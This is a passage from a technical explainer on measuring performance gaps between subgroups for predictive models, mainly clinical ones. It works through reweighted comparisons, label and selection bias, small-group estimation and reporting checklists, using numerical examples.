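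## What an explained gap does and does not show

In the original scan example, the model is right about 90% of group a's scans and 80% of group b's. A developer who wanted to defend the model could argue as follows:

1. The model's accuracy differs between the groups.
2. The groups have different shares of easy and hard scans.
3. On scans of the same difficulty, the model is equally accurate in both groups.
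4. The mix of scans therefore accounts for the gap.
5. The model is therefore not at fault.

The first four statements are true in this example. The last is sometimes right, but it doesn't follow from them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* estimates diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 American adults, and considers screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. This rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of White Americans without diabetes, because a larger share of Asian Americans have a risk above the threshold. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans would screen 75% of each group. But some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some White Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one. If the risk estimates are right, the gap in false positive rates is a poor reason to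 change the rule.

In the fourth statement, "accounts for" means only that the gap would disappear if both groups had the same mix of scans. The statement doesn't identify a cause. If every hard scan came from an old scanner, the type of scanner would account for the gap just as well as difficulty does, but the remedy would be a new scanner. The third statement is also uncertain in a real evaluation, because chance, cancellation or poor overlap can bring T_b close to zero.

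### A gap that better training would shrink

Suppose the developer retrains the model and raises its accuracy on hard scans from 70% to 85% in both groups.

| Model | Accuracy in group a | Accuracy in group b | Gap in points | T_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained | 93% | 89% | 4 | 0 |

The mix of scans explains the whole gap both before and after the retraining, yet the retraining removed six of the ten points. The gap is the product of two differences. Group b's share of hard scans is 40 points higher than group a's, and the original model is 25 points less accurate on hard scans than on easy ones (0.4 × 25 = 10). Retraining reduces the second difference to 10 points, which reduces the gap to 4 points (0.4 × 10 = 4). T_b is zero whatever the difference in accuracy between hard and easy scans, as long as that difference is the same in both groups.

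Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, even an arbitrarily poor subgroup-agnostic model has a T_a of zero when V is X. An evaluator therefore can't tell from this result whether a gap comes from the data or from a poor fit. The fit could be poor because the training data underrepresent some people or because the model has the wrong form.

Underrepresentation can cause a gap that T_b does not show. Suppose the model does badly on hard scans because the developer recruited few patients from group b, where hard scans are common. Neglect of group b then caused the gap, but T_b is zero because the model makes the same errors on group a's hard scans.

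Developers should not expect T_b to certify a model, but the result is still useful because it directs them to hard scans. It supports only the conclusion that the model is equally accurate on similar scans from the two groups. To decide how much of the gap is avoidable, developers need a benchmark, such as the accuracy of experienced radiologists on the same hard scans. If the radiologists reach 85%, at least six points are probably avoidable, and the true figure could be higher because a model might exist that outperforms them.

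A model can add to the differences that already exist in the data, so it can't always be defended as merely reproducing them. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show this and call the added disparity "introduced unfairness". In the earlier flu example, where older patients get a fever less often, 20% of both younger and older adults have flu. If the two groups are equally large, the best model that uses fever alone gives younger adults an average predicted risk of 21.6% and older adults 18.4%. A model that also uses age group gives both an average of 20%. This agrees with a general result from Ashurst and colleagues: for well-behaved loss functions, adding the sensitive attribute as an input removes the incentive to introduce such a difference.

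### Scores that leave out information

Weighting on the score has a similar limitation, because even a bad model can satisfy sufficiency. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the extreme example of a score equal to 1 minus the true risk. People with the same score have the same risk in every group, but the people with the lowest risk get the highest scores.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives a subtler example. A hypothetical algorithm uses information such as prior arrests to sort Black defendants into reoffending risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for White defendants. To complete the example, suppose both groups have the following distribution of true risk.

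| True risk | Share of each group | Score for Black defendants | Score for White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, since 20% of White defendants do reoffend. If a court detains everyone with a score above 30%, it detains a fifth of Black defendants and no White defendants. The false positive rate is then 15% for Black defendants and 0% for White defendants, and accuracy is 76% and 80%, respectively.

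Weighting on the score explains both gaps completely. If prior arrests determine the true risk, the two groups have the same distribution of prior arrests, so weighting on prior arrests explains no part of either gap. Among defendants with a true risk of 40%, the court detains every Black defendant and releases every White one. Controlling for the score does not reveal this disparity because the unfairness is in how the algorithm assigned the scores.

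Historical redlining worked similarly. A bank that wanted to deny loans to minority applicants could estimate risk from the neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores satisfy sufficiency, but the bank still turns away creditworthy applicants who live in riskier areas. Controlling for the model's inputs doesn't reveal this problem, because the neighbourhood is the only input. The evaluator needs relevant information the bank ignored, such as income.

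Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues knew of no evidence that organisations had deliberately ignored information when building risk scores. But inexperienced designers can leave out an important predictor by accident and produce the same effect.

### When the control variable reflects unequal treatment

Researchers studying wage gaps have long had to decide which differences between groups to hold constant. Jackson and VanderWeele considered how much of the wage gap between Black and White men would remain if both groups had the same childhood socioeconomic status, the same scores on an aptitude test taken in their youth, or both.

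| What the groups would have in common | Remaining gap in log wages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.41 | |
| Childhood socioeconomic status | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores | 0.14 | 66% |
| Both | 0.11 | 74% |

The estimate of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. But the explained share clearly depends on the choice of control variable.

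Test scores explain two thirds of the wage gap, but the explained part may still be an injustice that began before anyone entered the labour market. Jackson and VanderWeele describe how differences in test scores can arise from unequal treatment. As a result of the Jim Crow segregation laws, Black children were more likely to grow up in neighbourhoods with poorer schools, and schools more often placed Black pupils in less demanding classes.

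The case for controlling for test scores is that it helps show where the disparity arises. An employer can't change an applicant's schooling, but can pay equally skilled workers equally. An analysis that ignores skills can't show whether employers add to an existing disparity. The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants to know whether a model performs equally well on similar patients.

One objection to controlling for a variable is that it can remove the unfairness the evaluation should find. This objection is most persuasive when the institution using the model is also responsible for the difference in V. If a hospital sends group b's patients to its old scanner, poor scan quality is part of how the hospital treats group b. Controlling for scan quality would let the hospital use that decision to excuse the model's worse performance on group b.

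Some variables combine differences that people would judge differently. In an example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, educational opportunities affect both applicants' preparation for college and their scores on an admissions test. A committee might accept differences in preparation as a legitimate reason for different admission rates, but reject differences due to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. Controlling for the test score removes both kinds of difference. Separating them requires a causal model of how the scores arose, and deciding which are legitimate is a moral judgement.

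Turning that judgement into a strict rule for decisions can lead to worse outcomes. In a simulation where a million applicants competed for 250,000 places, the only policies that satisfied path-specific fairness, a formal criterion for blocking the illegitimate path, gave every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies would have admitted both more students from the disadvantaged group and better-prepared students overall. This is a reason to use the distinction to interpret gaps rather than to constrain decisions.

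An explained gap can also result from poor measurement of V. In the pneumonia example, records show low oxygen for 80% of group 1's pneumonia patients and 50% of group 2's. Suppose the true figure for group 2 is also 80%, but the hospital's sensor reads too high for 48 of its 160 pneumonia patients. With correct readings, the model would presumably flag 90% of those 48 patients instead of 60%, and its sensitivity in group 2 would rise from 75% to 84%, the same as in group 1. The faulty sensor would therefore have caused the entire gap. Weighting on recorded oxygen would still give a T of zero, because the model performs equally well in both groups for patients with the same reading.

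### Labels that are wrong more often in one group

So far, we have assumed that the outcomes in the data are correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

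The cause was unequal access to care. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so they incur higher costs. An evaluator who compares predicted with actual costs can find that the algorithm works equally well for both groups, because the actual costs used as the label have the same flaw as the predictions.

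A stand-in of this kind is a proxy label, and label bias arises when its relationship to the true outcome differs between groups. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a criterion that depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the true outcome causes the proxy, as illness causes spending, the proxy is unbiased when people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of the proxy in every group. If the proxy causes the true outcome, as high blood pressure can cause a stroke, the proxy is unbiased when people with the same value of the proxy have the same risk of the true outcome in every group.

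Even an unbiased proxy gives limited reassurance. If illness causes the proxy, and patients with the same score differ on the proxy between groups, they also differ in illness. But finding no difference on the proxy doesn't establish that there is none in illness, because a noisy proxy can hide it. In simulations, Mhasawade and colleagues found a smaller violation of sufficiency when they measured it with a noisier proxy.

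Mhasawade and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the health algorithm on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to match the size and structure of the original dataset. They first trained a model to predict costs without race. At the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at costs would see a violation of sufficiency and might add race to the inputs. When they did this, patients with the same score had about the same costs in both groups, but the gap in chronic conditions widened, making the model less fair with respect to health. A developer who saw only a T_a near zero for cost, with V = R, would have missed this.

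This conclusion assumes that the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased measure of health. Doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose, so if Black patients have less access to doctors, the true difference in health may be even larger.

The diabetes example has a similar weakness if the label is a doctor's diagnosis. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model predicted such diagnoses from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. It underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, compared with a label that also counted cases found by blood tests. The underestimate was greatest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race or ethnicity was an input. A screening programme based on these predictions would test too few people in all groups, and miss the most in those three.

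A test of sufficiency can miss such an error. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) points out that doctors underdiagnose heart disease more often in women than in men. Suppose a hospital's records capture 90% of cases in men and 60% in women, with no false diagnoses, and that these shares don't depend on the patient's other characteristics. If 30% of the men and 30% of the women with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis, their true risk is 33% for men (0.30 / 0.90) and 50% for women (0.30 / 0.60). With V = R, T is zero for the recorded diagnoses.

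If the records captured 75% of cases in both groups, the true risk would be 40% for both, and the scores would be too low by the same amount for men and women. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a model that satisfies sufficiency for the recorded labels can violate it for the true labels only if labelling error rates differ across groups. They also developed a training method that reduced the violation by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of overall accuracy, but it requires knowing each group's labelling error rates.

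When the error rates are unknown, an evaluator can ask how large the bias would have to be to change the conclusion. In the heart disease example, if records capture 90% of men's cases, a capture rate of 78% for women is enough to create a five-point difference in true risk at a score of 30%. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) automates this kind of analysis. The user draws a causal graph of the bias and sets a limit on its strength, and an algorithm calculates bounds on the fairness metric.

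### People missing from the data

Pfohl and colleagues represent selection bias by adding a selection node, S, to the causal graph. S is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and an arrow runs into S from each variable that directly affects a person's chance of inclusion.

Let Z be the model's inputs, which are either X alone or X and A. With enough data, the best model learns the risk among the people included, P(Y = 1 | Z, S = 1). By Bayes' rule,

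P(Y = 1 | Z, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Z) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, Z) / P(S = 1 | Z).

The model is therefore correct for the full population if the last two probabilities are equal. This happens when S ⊥ Y | Z, meaning that among people with the same inputs, those with the disease are as likely to enter the data as those without it.

**Selection on X.** Suppose the pneumonia data include 90% of patients with low oxygen and 30% of those with normal oxygen. The risk is still 40% at low oxygen and 10% at normal oxygen, so a model that learns these risks is valid for all patients, but the ordinary subgroup scores no longer describe all patients. With the original flagging rates, sensitivity would appear as 87.7% in group 1 and 82.5% in group 2, instead of 84% and 75%. The selection shrinks the apparent gap from 9 points to about 5, although T for oxygen is zero with or without it.

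The guarantee also requires that every kind of person has some chance of inclusion. Pfohl and colleagues simulated this case with a chance of inclusion that falls from 100% at X = 0 to zero at X = ±2.5. By calculation, about 31% of people in one group lie outside that range, so the model must extrapolate for them.

**Selection on Y.** Now suppose inclusion depends only on the true label, as when a hospital keeps records of sick patients more carefully than those of healthy ones. The formula is simpler with odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

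odds in the data = true odds × k, where k = P(S = 1 | Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0).

In the earlier simulation with inclusion rates of 80% and 40%, k is 2, so a score of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 18% in both groups. The scores are wrong, but a subgroup-aware model still satisfies sufficiency because k is the same for everyone.

**Selection on Y and A.** If k differs between groups, the same score corresponds to different true risks. In the earlier simulation of this case, k is 0.625 in one group and 0.3125 in the other. A score of 30% from the best subgroup-aware model corresponds to a true risk of 41% in the first group and 58% in the second. An evaluator who tests this model on data with the same selection bias would find that sufficiency holds.

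The same problem can arise when selection depends on Y and X, even if it doesn't depend directly on A. k then varies with X, and the groups may have different mixes of X at the same score. The following table gives the general results for a subgroup-aware model that is Bayes-optimal in the selected data.

| Inclusion depends on | Scores in the full population |
|---|---|
| X, A or both | Correct in every group |
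| Y alone | Wrong, but the same score means the same risk in every group |
| Y together with X, A or both | The same score can mean different risks in different groups |

The evaluator can't tell from the selected data which row applies, and needs outside information, such as a disease registry or follow-up of a random sample of the people left out. If that information provides an estimate of k for each group, dividing the odds by k corrects the scores. Without such information, a zero T_a describes only the people in the data.

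### Accurate prediction as a fairness goal

Even with correct labels and representative data, whether an explained gap means the model is fair depends on what the predictions are used for. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting the label as accurately as possible for every subgroup serves the fairness goal. They consider this justified when people at higher risk benefit more from the intervention and there is enough of it for everyone who should receive it.

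The health algorithm did not automatically meet either condition. Such care programmes have a limited number of places, and the sickest patients don't necessarily benefit the most from them. If moderately ill patients in one group would benefit more, an accurate ranking by illness could give places to people who would benefit less. Pfohl and colleagues therefore emphasise that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects people, and isn't an inherent property of the model.

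The theory in Pfohl and colleagues' paper mainly concerns Bayes-optimal models. The weighted comparison doesn't separate errors that better training could remove from errors that no model with the same inputs could avoid, and the paper leaves that separation to future work. In the scan example, T_b doesn't show whether the developer could also remove the four points that remain after retraining.

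## Using weighted and standard evaluations together

Suppose a model reads scans from two equally large groups of patients. In group a, 40% of the scans are easy, and the model reads 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones correctly. In group b, 80% are easy, and the model reads 85% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Its accuracy is 80% in both groups (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, and 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60%). An ordinary subgroup evaluation therefore shows no gap, although the model is ten percentage points less accurate for group b on both kinds of scan.

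The weighted comparison does find the shortfall. Over both groups combined, the model is correct on 88.3% of easy scans and 67.5% of hard ones. Weighting these rates by group b's mix of scans gives an M_b of 84.2%, so T_b is −4.2 points. The table shows what an evaluator could report with 500 patients from each group. Its intervals treat each group's mix of scans as fixed.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
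|---|---|---|
| Group b minus group a, ordinary accuracy | 0 | −4.8 to +4.8 |
| T_b | −4.2 | −6.2 to −2.1 |
| Group b minus group a, on group b's mix | −10 | −14.3 to −5.7 |
| Group b minus group a, on group a's mix | −10 | −16.8 to −3.2 |

If the model were as accurate on group b's scans as on similar scans from group a, its accuracy in group b would be 90%. The DISDE method of Cai and colleagues splits the zero accuracy gap between the groups into +6 points from moving group a to the shared distribution, −10 points from the difference between the groups on that distribution, and +4 points from moving group b back to its own mix of scans. The gap is zero because group b's easier scans exactly offset the model's worse performance on similar scans.

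The original scan example has the opposite problem. Accuracy was 90% in group a and 80% in group b, but T_b was zero, so an evaluator who reported only the weighted result would omit that the model misreads group b's scans at twice the rate of group a's. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using weighted evaluations alongside ordinary ones.

### A procedure for reporting both

Pfohl and colleagues also recommend stating causal assumptions explicitly and choosing control variables based on how the data were generated. In their experiments, they controlled for X, Y and R in turn, compared three kinds of model and plotted calibration curves. The procedure below combines these steps with some others inferred from the method's weaknesses. The order of the steps is also inferred.

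1. Describe the population in which the model will be used and how the evaluation data differ from it. State whether X probably causes Y or the reverse, and how the groups probably differ.
2. Report each subgroup's ordinary scores with confidence intervals, the number of people and the number with the outcome.
3. Choose the control variables, the metrics and the smallest difference that would matter before seeing any subgroup results.
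4. Check how accurately V predicts the subgroup, and whether the weighted population resembles the subgroup.
5. Calculate T_a with V = X, V = Y and V = R, and with any other variable of interest, such as disease severity.
6. Compare a subgroup-agnostic model, a subgroup-aware model and a separate model for each subgroup.
7. Plot a calibration curve for each subgroup.
8. Compare the groups directly on several reference distributions, including each group's own mix.

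The third step matters because an evaluator who is free to try many control variables can usually find one that makes a gap look smaller. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical models, advises researchers to define subgroups in advance instead of exploring them after seeing the results. Pfohl and colleagues consider the weighted tests useful for checking hypotheses such as covariate shift even when the causal structure is unknown.

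The sixth step is to test whether group membership adds information. If a subgroup-aware model has a clearly lower log loss than a subgroup-agnostic one, people with the same X have different risks in different groups. If there is no improvement, the risks may be the same, X may already reveal the subgroup, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. If separate models do better than the subgroup-aware model, the shared model probably fits some subgroup poorly, as seemed to happen with the "Other" group in the census data. Separate models can also do worse, because each has less training data.

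Correcting a substantial error in the scores can improve log loss only slightly. In the earlier heart attack example, giving the model each person's group corrects a five-point error in the predicted risk for both groups, but log loss falls only from 0.336 to 0.325 in group 1 and from 0.509 to 0.500 in group 2. A calibration curve would show the five-point errors directly.

Pfohl and colleagues drew their curves by dividing the scores into ten bins at the deciles and calculating the share of people in each bin who had the outcome. They added Wilson intervals, which are confidence intervals for proportions that work reasonably well with small samples but are still wide for them. If 6 of the 30 patients in a bin have the disease, the interval for their risk runs from about 10% to 37%.

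An outside evaluator often can't retrain a commercial model, but can still carry out most of these steps using the model's scores and the true outcomes. In place of the sixth step, the evaluator can fit a small model that predicts the outcome from the score and the subgroup. If including the subgroup improves predictions on new data, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups.

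### Reading combinations of results

The table below covers common patterns for a subgroup-agnostic model, assuming correct labels and representative data. A dagger marks an inference that goes beyond the paper by Pfohl and colleagues. Unmarked readings follow from their theory, and unmarked checks are steps they used in their experiments.

| Ordinary gap | T_a for X | T_a for Y | T_a for R | Reading | Next check |
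|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Near zero | Not zero | Either | Different mixes of X account for the gap, though the model may still be poor | Whether X reveals the subgroup, and whether better training would help† |
| Yes | Not zero | Near zero | Not zero | Different prevalence accounts for the gap | Whether adding the subgroup as an input improves predictions |
| Yes | Not zero | Not zero | Near zero | Different distributions of scores account for the gap | Whether the model leaves out useful information† |
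| Yes | Not zero | Not zero | Not zero | None of the three variables explains the gap | Calibration curves and the three kinds of model |
| Yes | Either | Near zero | Near zero | The test has probably missed a difference† | Sample size and other metrics† |
| No | Not zero | Either | Either | The mix of X hides a difference between similar people† | Performance in each category and on both groups' mixes† |
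| No | Near zero | Either | Not zero | The same score means different risks, but this metric shows no gap† | Calibration curves and other metrics |
| No | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | No sign of a difference on this metric† | Statistical power, other metrics and possible cancellation† |

The results in the fifth row can't all be true of an imperfect model. If people with the same label have the same distribution of scores in every group, and people with the same score have the same risk in every group, then the groups have the same joint distribution of scores and labels, and no gap can exist. (This assumes that both labels occur at every score.) At least one of the two near-zero results must therefore be a failure to detect a difference, because of chance, cancellation or the choice of metric.

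"Near zero" should mean that the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive. For accuracy and other simple averages, the evaluator should also divide T_a by the average of 1 − P(A = a | V) within the subgroup before applying the margin. In the hidden shortfall example, sampling 5,000 patients from each group instead of 500 would narrow the interval for T_b to about −4.8 to −3.5, which lies within a margin of five points. Dividing T_b by 5/12 recovers the actual ten-point difference, which is well outside the margin.

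For a subgroup-aware model, non-zero results for X and Y are harder to interpret, as explained earlier. The result for R is more informative because a clearly non-zero value means the model fits at least one subgroup poorly.

### Small groups

Dividing people by race, sex and age together quickly produces groups with only a few people, whose ordinary scores are very noisy. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that estimates each group's performance from its own data and information from related groups, such as those of the same sex or age.

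As a simplified example, suppose a model's overall accuracy is 85%, and accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of five points. The model's observed accuracy is 70% in a group of 20 patients. An estimate from so few patients is unreliable, so the method moves it most of the way towards the overall figure, to about 81%. With 500 patients, the estimate would be about 71%.

SureMap chooses how far to move the estimates with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the resulting error without setting any data aside. Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by taking small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with results from the full datasets. SureMap was significantly more accurate than the alternatives on hospital and census data, especially for small groups. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as an older method of the same type.

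SureMap can also use summary results from other organisations that evaluate the same model. In one test, a model trained on Californian census data made predictions for 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, sharing results roughly halved the typical error compared with estimating each group separately, and improved the estimates for 48 of the 50.

Moving estimates towards each other has the drawback of making groups look more alike. In the example with 20 patients, an observed shortfall of 15 points shrinks to about four. Khodak and colleagues warn that this could make conclusions about fairness too optimistic, and stress the need to check confidence intervals. SureMap also estimates ordinary performance, so it would not reveal the hidden shortfall unless the evaluator defined separate groups for easy and hard scans.

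### Finding the people affected

T_a averages over everyone in a subgroup, so it can miss a problem that affects only some of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, a method that searches for such people. It compares a model's performance in two settings, such as the hospital where developers trained it and a new hospital. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of performance that would matter.

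SHIFT works in two stages. The first tests whether any sufficiently large group has lost too much performance because its mix of covariates changed. A separate test in the same stage checks whether any group has lost too much because outcomes changed among people with the same covariates. If either test detects such a loss, the second stage tests whether a change in a few variables is enough to explain it. SHIFT flags those variables if the test fails to reject that explanation, so with little data it may flag variables unrelated to the loss.

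An evaluator could apply the same method to two demographic groups by treating one as the old setting and the other as the new one. In the hidden shortfall example, the test for changed outcomes could detect the ten-point difference, because the method separates it from the benefit of group b's easier scans. The test detects only losses, so the evaluator should run it twice, swapping the groups' roles the second time.

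In one case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to one that serves many disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The SHIFT test flagged the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the error, the test no longer found a significant loss from the change in covariates. Weighting on the faulty variable could have made the loss look like the result of a real difference between the patients.

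In another case, a model that predicts public health insurance lost accuracy when it moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. A targeted update, limited to the affected group and the demographic variables that SHIFT flagged, raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while ordinary retraining raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted update was better.

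### Dividing a gap among several causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a change in performance among the parts of the process that generates the data. One part might be the distribution of age, and another the distribution of vital signs at a given age. The method uses weights to estimate performance when only some of these parts have changed. It then assigns each part its Shapley value, which is the part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could change.

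The hidden shortfall has two parts, the mix of scans and the model's accuracy on each kind of scan. Switching group a to group b's mix raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, and then switching to group b's accuracy rates lowers it to 80%. Switching the accuracy rates first lowers accuracy to 70%, and then switching the mix raises it to 80%. In either order, the mix contributes +10 points and the accuracy rates −10. With only two parts, the method gives the same answer as Kitagawa's.

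The method can handle more parts, but it requires a known causal graph in which every variable is observed. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's error changes by the same amount whether the shift begins in X or in Y, so the change in performance alone isn't enough to identify the source. The method's ratio weights can also be unstable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, moving it from hospitals in the American Midwest to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the performance loss by 36.6%. This is encouraging, but they had created the age difference themselves, so they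 knew that age should be part of the explanation.

### What reporting guidance asks for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published in 2024, is a checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. Authors should also describe known health inequalities, report differences between demographic groups in the data, and say whether they prepared the data and assessed outcomes consistently across groups. These items could help readers spot plausible control variables and biased labels.

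The statement warns that subgroup results can be misleading if the evaluation data don't represent the target population. However, none of its items call for comparing similar people across subgroups, and it doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Its separate checklist for abstracts includes performance estimates but doesn't mention subgroups, so an abstract can follow the checklist and still omit a large performance gap between subgroups.

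The STARD-AI guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, by Sounderajah and colleagues, adds 18 new or modified items to an earlier checklist. It addresses bias and fairness, and encourages authors to describe their datasets and how they evaluated the AI.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency. According to the text reprinted by Innolitics, its strategies for addressing bias include collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. The draft also contains an example model card, a short summary of a model for its users. A manufacturer could report the ordinary subgroup scores in the model card and the weighted comparisons, with their control variables and assumptions, in the full submission.
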